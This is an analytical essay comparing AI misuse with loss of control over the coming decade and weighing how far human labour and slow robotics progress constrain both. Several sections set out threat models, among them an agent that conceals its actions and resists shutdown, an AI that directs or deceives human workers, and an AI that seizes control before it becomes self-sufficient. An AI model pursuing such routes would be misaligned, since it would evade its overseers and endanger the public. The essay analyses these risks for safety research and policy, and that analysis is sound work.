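# AI systems or the people directing them: which is the larger catastrophic risk in the next decade, and how far human labour limits both

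## What does it mean to ask whether AI or people are the greater danger?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people cause, mass death or comparable damage. Researchers and governments usually divide it by where the harm starts. A person may deliberately use an AI system to do harm, or an AI system may do harm that nobody in charge of it wanted. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that machines could escape human control in the early days of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Misuse became a practical concern for AI companies in 2025, when several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

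Some writers argue that people are the nearer danger for the next ten years or so, because robots cannot yet do the physical work that a very destructive project requires, and such projects still need people to direct them, run the tools and put things together. These writers conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the people who use AI. Whether they are right depends mostly on facts about robots, laboratories and computer networks, but also on what "greater danger" means. Two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if one means the chance of fifty deaths and the other means the chance of human extinction.

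### Misuse, loss of control and the cases in between

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system that people cannot readily stop as it pursues goals that nobody in charge of it intended.

A hacker who wants to black out a city might ask a chatbot for technical advice and do everything else by hand, so that the AI system is only an adviser. The hacker might instead give the whole job to an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. The hacker then only types one instruction. In a third case, there is no hacker. The electricity company runs its own agent to save money, and the agent cuts off customers, conceals this from the staff and resists their attempts to shut it down.

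The cases form a scale, but the amount of human labour and the presence of human malice change at different points on it. The person using the chatbot and the hacker using an agent both intend harm, but the hacker has almost no work left to do. People at the company do about as little work as the hacker, but none of them intends the harm their agent causes.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), also sorts cases by intent. It separates misuse, where a user intends harm, from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, because the two require different defences. Mistakes are a third category, which includes an agent overloading a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Such a mistake is not a loss of control as long as engineers can step in.

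Other definitions are narrower or wider, so estimates based on them may not be comparable. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use that goes against the developer's wishes. This excludes companies and governments that build AI systems for their own harmful ends, even though they already have a great deal of power. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the word for any existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than autonomous AI, so it includes unintended infrastructure collapse and slow social decay. Definitions of loss of control also vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for decisions until they no longer really make them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)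 includes such gradual change.

Cases where a person deliberately lets an AI system loose are hard to classify. The *Singapore Consensus* lists this as one way loss of control could happen. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a person might act out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment to AI systems and a wish to free them. They are very unsure how common such people are. A workable rule is to classify these cases by whose goals the system is pursuing. If the person who released it wanted the harm, that is misuse, even if nobody can regain control of the system. It becomes loss of control with a human trigger when the system goes on to do things that person never wanted.

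The rule will not settle every case. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own files, which combines misalignment with misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect most real cases to be mixtures, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category. People play a part even when no one means any harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires that a system be capable of undermining human control, that it tend to do so, and that people deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity.

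### Director, operator, assembler

A harmful project involves three jobs. The director chooses the aim. The operator runs the tools, such as software, instruments and accounts. The assembler does the physical work, including maintenance. A lone attacker does all three jobs, while a wartime weapons programme divides them among thousands of people.

An AI system can fill one job while people fill the others. The chatbot in the blackout example fills none of the three jobs, but it makes the hacker better at all of them. The hacker's agent is the operator, and the electricity company's agent has become both director and operator. In every version, though, people built the power lines and data centres and still repair them. This reliance on people may not matter much for harm done wholly through computers, since the machinery is already there, but a project that has to produce a physical object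 still needs somebody to make it.

People who do physical work for an AI system need not be willing accomplices. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) expect an AI system far better than humans at intellectual work to rely on robots eventually. Until then, they think, it would probably act through people or through remote-controlled machines such as drones. If it acted through people, the AI would direct them while they did the assembly, and some of them might not know what they were working on.

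The human-labour bottleneck is the claim that harmful projects are limited by their need for people, especially to do physical work. Much of the support for this claim comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A novice can read that dough should be kneaded until it is elastic, but an experienced baker knows by touch when to stop. Laboratory and workshop skills are often similar, and to the extent that a project depends on them, a beginner with perfect written instructions from an AI system would still fall short. How far short is disputed. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons.

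The need for human labour limits human attackers too. A terrorist who cannot find skilled helpers is stuck for much the same reason as an AI system that cannot do physical work. But a person can do at least some of that work themselves, while an AI system, for now, mostly has to rely on people for it.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

"Catastrophe" means little without a number attached, and the numbers in use differ enormously. One of the lowest is in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that the state enacted in September 2025 and that obliges large developers, among other things, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The definition, in the text that AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in its archive of AI legislation, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury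 for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
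- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is misuse, with the AI system as adviser. Evading control is close to loss of control, though the law sets a lower bar than Bengio and colleagues do. The clause on unsupervised conduct applies when oversight is absent, regardless of who wanted the harm, so it can cover an agent that a criminal set loose as well as one that went wrong by itself. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so its definition, like that of Shah and colleagues, leaves out some of the most powerful actors that could direct AI systems.

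The bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties is arbitrary. An earlier version set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators had halved it by the time of the Assembly's September 2025 analysis.

Forecasters often use a far higher threshold. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. One of its surveys, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers the chance that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that AI directly causes one on that scale. That would mean more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times California's threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not qualify, since Grey and Segerie put its toll at 50 to 100 million, roughly 3 to 6% of the people then living. They still list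 it as a catastrophe, but their own threshold is about a tenth of humanity *affected*, which mass unemployment could meet.

Extinction is the death of every human being. It would kill only ten times as many people as the forecasters' catastrophe, but it is much harder to bring about, because no group can be left alive anywhere. It is also distinct from "existential catastrophe", a term common in this literature. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, notes that existential risk includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if some people survive. Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that existential catastrophe cannot be defined as extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe.

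The choice of threshold probably affects whether AI or people look like the greater danger. Attackers have killed more than fifty people in a single attack many times without AI, so plenty of people would direct an AI system to cause a catastrophe at California's threshold. Far fewer would want to kill a tenth of humanity, and hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, including themselves and their families. An AI system with its own goals would not necessarily share that reluctance. If we consider only intent, a higher threshold therefore makes a catastrophe directed by people look less likely relative to one that an AI system causes in pursuit of its own goals. But killing more people also takes more physical work, and an AI system that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. We cannot settle which of these considerations is stronger by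 choosing a definition.

"Near-term" here means roughly the next ten years, to about 2036, which is a long time in this field. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. They also report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten more years at that pace would bring about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. We can't count on the trend lasting that long, but an argument based on what AI cannot do today covers only the early part of the decade. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build very powerful systems by 2030, and they plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of *non-physical* tasks, which excludes the assembler's job.

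### Likelier, worse, or easier to reduce

People who call one risk "bigger" may mean that it is more probable, that it would be more severe, or that effort spent on it would do more good. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of probability and severity. They describe the probability of loss of control as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme. Some of the experts they cite think it could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible.

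Martin's survey of misuse scenarios illustrates how the top risk can depend on whether one ranks by plausibility or severity. It rates the slow decay of institutions as the most plausible kind of misuse but only low to moderate in severity, and war as moderately plausible but high in severity. Martin says the scores rest on intuition, so they are not evidence about which scenario to expect.

How far a risk can be reduced is a separate question from how probable or severe it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 10% chance of a misuse attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of control that kills 800 million. The attack is a thousand times more probable, but loss of control is far worse and has the higher expected toll, at 80,000 deaths against 1,000. Now suppose a fixed budget could either halve the chance of the attack or cut the chance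 of losing control by a relative 0.5%. Spending it on misuse would save 500 lives in expectation, compared with 400 for loss of control. If the budget could cut the chance of losing control by 1% instead, it would save 800 lives there, making that the better use of the money. Nobody can measure a safeguard's effect precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Within each kind of risk, some dangers are also easier to reduce than others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do either with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

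Efforts to reduce one risk can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider alignment, the usual remedy for loss of control, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. A system that reliably does what its users want will do so for malicious users too, and if it is powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever commands it holds that power. A misaligned system might seize control for itself, but it would be of little use to a would-be dictator because he could not steer it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

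Their argument concerns future systems that outdo humans at virtually all intellectual work, so it applies less to the weaker systems of the next few years. They also treat the conflict as a trade-off that researchers must study for each technique, and they think some approaches to alignment could avoid it. Some safeguards already seem to. Shah and colleagues plan to use monitoring and access limits both to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile users and to contain a system that its own developers cannot trust.

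## Why might AI be unable to cause a catastrophe without human workers?

The view that people are the nearer danger rests on the human-labour bottleneck. Spelled out, the argument has three assumptions (1, 2 and 4) and two conclusions (3 and 5):

1. A catastrophe takes sustained physical work, such as making weapons, moving materials and keeping machines running.
2. Robots will not be able to do that work within the next ten years.
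3. So people will have to do it.
4. People will refuse, notice what is going on or fail, unless some human leadership wants the result.
5. So the decisive choice stays with people.

The claim about physical work (1) depends on how much damage AI can do through computers alone. The claim about robots (2) depends on how soon machines could do the physical work people do now. The claim about refusal (4) depends on whether an AI system could get people to do the work by hiring, persuading or tricking them. Even if all three hold, the remaining danger depends on how much AI helps people who want to do physical harm, and on what rulers do once they need fewer people.

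### Robots that need robots to repair them

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee made an early version of this case in a 2014 Vox article responding to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Robots will not achieve world domination* (Electronic Design, 2014) summarised his five reasons for doubting that machines could take over, one of which is that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Lee conceded that robots might someday do that work. But he argued that robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be extremely complex and would need more robots to service them, and so on without end. Living things avoid this problem because they start from the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself. Lee saw no equivalent in robotics and did not expect one soon.

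The regress would end if robots formed a closed system, in which some machine could make and fit a replacement for every part that wears out. Similarly, we don't need an endless series of better doctors, because doctors can treat each other. Lee's point is stronger as a claim about how large and complicated that system would be, and he has a strong case for that claim. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Lee, she explains that such a system would have to keep its power plants running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. The two disagree by decades about when that might happen.

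Another of Lee's reasons from 2014 looks weaker now. He argued that nobody has written down most of the information that hard problems require, and he compared a machine to a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese, who would never become fluent. Language models have since become fluent in Chinese by training mostly on text. They may still be unable to learn welding that way, but their fluency is a reason not to decide in advance which skills a machine can't learn from text.

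Lee also argued that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power, since scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. He thought any plausible takeover would need thousands of people to cooperate, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at recruiting them for an evil plot. This is an early form of the claim about refusal. But a scientist is a weak recruiter to compare a machine with. Some humans have recruited thousands of people to terrible causes, and a machine only as persuasive as they were would already be dangerous.

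Lee returned to the subject in "Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world" (2023), an essay for the newsletter Understanding AI. He argued that intelligence helps a would-be conqueror, but that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. He concluded that people should keep control of the physical world.

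In the comments under the essay, one reader cited the European conquest of North America as a case of a more intelligent group overpowering a less intelligent one. Another replied that the Europeans were no smarter and won because they brought guns and diseases. Without modern tools, this reader argued, they would have needed decades to make a gun from scratch. The reply supports Lee's argument, since it shows that know-how is of little use until somebody has made the equipment. But an AI system would start in a world that already has factories, power grids and weapons, and might only need to gain control of some of them.

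### Would an AI that needs people protect them?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues go further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that even a superintelligent AI, one better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would have reason to want us alive, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It might decide that people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables all ran without us. They expect automation on that scale to take a long time, because robotics advances far more slowly than software, and they think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

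This dependence gives people only limited protection. An AI would have a reason to keep enough workers alive to run its power stations, but no reason to leave them in charge or to spare everybody else. The argument also assumes that the AI has the goal of staying in operation and reasons well about how to do so. Richards and colleagues themselves think that AI could accidentally play a part in killing many people, potentially millions, and that flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. Their example is AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system that behaves unexpectedly. Such a system would not take its dependence on human workers into account.

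The nuclear example also shows a gap in the claim about physical work. Nuclear weapons take an enormous amount of labour, but people have already done most of it, and they did it to deter enemies rather than to help a machine. A catastrophe can therefore depend on years of human work even if none of the workers had a chance to refuse to help cause it.

An AI might also manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. Richards and colleagues respond by recommending better education and software similar to phishing filters to counter the scams and false statements that people already face from AI. They think predicting a superintelligence's tactics might be interesting but suggests no concrete safeguards. That may be sensible advice about priorities, but it does not show that the manipulation would fail.

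### A genius in a prison cell

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, a post on the blog Fake Nous, the philosopher Michael Huemer says he thinks humans will probably give themselves advantages over a very capable AI that it could not overcome even with a perfect strategy. He gives the example of a genius such as Einstein or Newton in prison, who would beat the guard in a fair contest of wits but never gets out because he is the one locked in the cell. His other example is chess. The program AlphaZero would almost certainly beat the champion Magnus Carlsen on equal terms, but Huemer expects Carlsen to win every time if AlphaZero has to start without one of its knights.

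Whether people can contain an AI system depends on whether they keep their advantages over it. They would give most of these away by letting it manage accounts, order supplies and schedule staff. AI agents are useful largely because their owners give them access to email, company software and bank accounts, so there is steady commercial pressure to grant that access.

Huemer thinks people are the real threat, because we already know that some of them would kill as many people as they could. He calls it lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make. He argues that if a cheap and widely available technology could wipe out humanity, somebody would use it deliberately.

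The need for human workers gives us no reason to think that a lone attacker is more dangerous than an AI system. If one deranged person could use some technology to kill everyone, the job would take very little labour, and an AI would need only one willing or deceived helper. If the job takes thousands of workers, a lone attacker couldn't do it either, and the people to fear are those who already command thousands, such as heads of state. A lone attacker would be more dangerous than an AI only if they were much more likely to want the harm, or much better at the small amount of physical work involved.

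Technology journalist Franzen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, without relying on AI's need for human workers. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. If one did turn on us, he thinks we could fight back with tools that include equally powerful AIs. He sees a much higher risk that people will train AI systems and send them on destructive missions against other people.

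This claim is mainly about motives, so capable robots would not refute it, though they would refute Lee's. Its weak step is the inference from intelligence to good will. Huemer's post includes a counterexample: Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who reportedly had an IQ of 167 and killed three people with bombs. Huemer thinks that more intelligent people are generally less inclined to hurt others, and that intelligent machines may be too, but he admits that a single intelligent species is not much evidence.

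### The RAND study of extinction

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND tried to test the idea more systematically in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they excluded disasters that left survivors who could rebuild the species.

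They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route, though the war itself would be cataclysmic.
- **Pandemics:** they could not rule out extinction, but an AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** they judged this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but it was unclear to them what part AI would play.

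Vermeer's team concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would fail, the team found, unless it had extinction as its objective, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping while it avoided detection, and kept running without human maintainers.

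An AI trying to wipe out humanity would need human labour, or a substitute for it, at two stages. To begin acting in the physical world, it would need either people's help or generally capable robots, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). As people died, it would have to operate without them, and the infrastructure that AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down. Even an AI that was very good at recruiting helpers would therefore fail to cause extinction if robots could not replace them.

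People who wanted to kill everyone would also have to hide their plans and reach the last survivors, so these obstacles do not make people the more likely cause of extinction. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to, so he does not regard them as a permanent barrier. He supports investment in AI safety research but opposes a halt to AI development.

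Critics of the study reply that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any method it chose, rather than kill everyone in a single campaign. Conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule. The critics point to the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI in control could order people to build whatever it lacked, and it would have no need to hurry. The critics also see no reason an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods the team picked.

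I find the point about timing persuasive.

If an AI took control in 2034 but needed human workers until 2060, humanity would still exist in 2036 but might already have lost its last chance to prevent extinction. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI without an army would first have to acquire one, or some equally frightening threat, and might need people to do so. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that we should worry even about AIs without bodies, as we would about a vast population of skilled people on another planet attacking us through the internet.

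AI would also need different abilities to take control than to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says humanity could lose control only if AI became much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these is a manual skill, and Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so progress in robotics is a poor guide to how close a loss of control might be.

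### Who decides when people do the work?

If robots stay clumsy for ten years and people have to do all the physical work, a harmful project will need human workers, but an AI could still make the decisions and direct them.

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee grants that with enough willing workers, an AI model could run a whole society, making all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them. He thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. He estimates that it would take tens of millions of people, and he doesn't think they would put up with it. His argument therefore depends on people refusing to cooperate, because the clumsiness of robots is not enough to support it.

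However, people can refuse to help only if they understand what they are helping with. A commenter on Lee's 2023 essay gives the example of a large warehouse where staff pick and pack items as a computer directs, and would have no idea if a rogue AI had taken over the computer. Another participant had trouble seeing how such small manipulations could lead to taking over the world, and Lee argues that officials and workers would notice somebody building factories for a robot army. Both sides may be right about their own examples. A project is harder to hide the larger it is and the stranger its product looks, so the claim that workers would refuse is strongest for a conventional army and weakest for a project that is small or resembles ordinary business.

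People may also knowingly help with part of a plan without wanting the outcome. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, most of the fighters on his side were local allies with their own reasons for opposing the Aztecs. He could not have won without them, but they did not choose the colonial rule that followed.

Ordinary employment could have a similar effect. In *The Industrial Explosion*, the research group Forethought describes how AI might greatly speed up industrial growth. In the first stage, AI systems direct human labourers, making physical production more efficient. In the next, AI-directed robots replace human physical labour in fully autonomous factories. Workers in the first stage would help remove the need for human labour, even if they didn't want a catastrophe or know that one was possible. Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow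 humanity sooner, since many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

### Extinction needs more than a catastrophe does

The need for human workers is a much better argument against extinction than against a catastrophe. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which his team would not count as extinction.

An AI would not have to meet all four RAND requirements to kill a tenth of humanity rather than everyone. It would not have to survive without maintainers, because most people, including most engineers, would still be alive. It would not have to reach isolated communities. It may not need a harmful objective, if the accident that Richards and colleagues describe is possible. It would still need some control over dangerous physical systems and, in many cases, some human help. Both could be modest at California's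 threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, since a single failure in equipment that people already run might be enough.

The RAND study supports the claim that an AI could not cause human extinction while it still depended on people to keep it running, but not the broader claim that AI is unable to cause a catastrophe without human workers. The narrower claim is substantially reassuring for anyone concerned mainly with extinction within ten years, provided that self-sufficient AI is more than ten years away and that a loss of control before then would be reversible.

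The danger would not be small even if a human directed the AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power that such a system would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. The need for human workers also restrains human directors, so robots good enough to replace soldiers and skilled accomplices would remove that limit for rulers and terrorists as well as for an AI acting for itself.

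## How soon could machines do the physical work that people do now?

Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, mostly for narrow jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, cites an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The claim that robots will not be able to do the physical work a catastrophe would require within ten years is about a different kind of robot, one that could go wherever people now work, use the tools there and cope when something went wrong.

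People have expected general-purpose robots for decades. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the forecasts. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told Time magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that general-purpose robots are ten years away, but it is weaker evidence about whether the specific obstacles that held back earlier robots remain.

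### Touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that touch is the largest of these obstacles. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for more than thirty years. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take over most human jobs within two years.

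The smooth skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed, and the same task takes her four times as long. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the one she finally gets hold of. Her muscles and eyes work as well as before, and she can still feel with the rest of her hand.

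Most humanoid companies train their robots without data on touch. Figure and Tesla, two of the best known, planned in 2025 to rely on video of people doing everyday tasks. Video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Other developers have a person steer the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times over, but the person feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, guesses that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels but not for starting a screw in its hole.

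Sceptics were wrong when they argued that a machine could not learn to talk from text alone because it had never encountered the things that words refer to, so similar doubts about robots may also be wrong. Brooks answers that language models, speech recognition and image labelling all learned from signals that people had already shaped to suit human senses. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent much of the twentieth century working out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch, so robots have no large store of touch data to learn from.

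This explains why robots find touch hard to learn, but it doesn't show that they need it for every job. One reader of the essay brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but has a job and lives independently. Brooks replied that Stenger is a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing demand a different level of dexterity. He added that without touch, nobody can pick the right object out of a bag they can't see into. Other readers suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with infrared, ultrasound and other sensors that people lack. Brooks did not object, since he is attacking the plan to use ordinary cameras alone. His argument is therefore strong against that method but weaker as a forecast of what all robots will be able to do by 2036.

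Brooks thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, partly because nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Factories still mostly use suction cups and two-fingered grippers, a design from the mid-1960s. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in February that Brooks was still calling the all-purpose humanoid assistant "pure fantasy thinking".

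### Reliability, energy, repair and cost

A robot that performs a task well in a video may still be useless for a day's work. Suppose a job has fifty steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it will complete the job only about 13% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Real robots can often try again, so this estimate is too pessimistic for mistakes like dropping a bolt, but it is about right for mistakes they can't undo, like cutting a cable or cracking a silicon wafer.

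The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose doubts about a robot takeover are described above, draws the same lesson from self-driving cars in his 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra. He says that Waymo's robotaxi software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years earlier, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

One problem with walking machines is that they waste so much energy. Human tendons store energy from one step and release it in the next. Brooks explains that today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. If it falls anyway, its legs swing about with all that energy. A robot twice as tall is about eight times as heavy and needs at least eight times as much energy to stay upright. Brooks advises people to keep three metres away from any full-sized walking robot, and he expects no regulator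 to approve humanoids for work among people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk. A commenter, apparently from the team that makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can fence humanoids off, as they already do with other industrial robots, and that a version safe enough to leave the enclosure was about 24 months away.

The danger of humanoid robots falling on people would not be much of an obstacle to an AI system trying to do without people. It matters mainly because it limits how many humanoids companies can sell in the meantime, and so how many would be available to such a system.

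Lee worries more about repair. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and breaks down after a few days. A human body can work for decades in varied conditions, and a cut finger heals. If the motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will make money from it. Robots would also struggle to do the repairs themselves, because their hands are bad at jobs that depend on touch, such as replacing a small motor inside an elbow.

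Even robots that work can be slow to spread if they cost too much to run. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects thin profits and the human labour the robots need. Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Lee says that for many tasks, a cheaper and tougher robot can already do 90% of the work, as long as a person brings it the box of parts.

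### What robots could do by late 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model, a type of AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this type. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

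Robots that do well in a laboratory often do badly outside it, though this one apparently did not. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line. But Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line was moving. A 96% success rate could mean 24 brackets out of 25 or 9,600 out of 10,000, and we can't tell whether a person would have done the job in half the time. Metal brackets are also rigid and hard to damage. The trial is at most what Epoch AI calls a pilot deployment, a stage below production, where a robot has to prove its economic value.

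Google's results for the previous version, released in July, varied widely by task, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. An Apollo robot with many-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, presumably because that requires lining up the thread. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, closed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. Google says the November model succeeds 30% to 100% more often than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so even doubling a 36% success rate would leave the robot failing 28% of the time.

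General-purpose language models can now control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

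The models' abilities varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the navigation task, every model walked to its goal without bumping a package out of place on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

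The conveyor task looks most like factory work, and a perfect score on it is impressive for a model that had practised it five times. But a simulation leaves out much of what Lee worries about. A simulated elbow doesn't wear out over months of use, and a scene that lasts for one task can't show what would happen in the eleventh hour of a shift.

Tests on physical robots give lower scores. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computation for the model, or about $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot.

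Playground, a company that benchmarks robot-control software, is much more impressed by the speed of progress. It rates programs roughly as chess federations rate players, based on which programs outscore which others. The leading program's odds of beating a fixed rival from October 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. There was no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading program's odds on them then rose 21-fold by late November.

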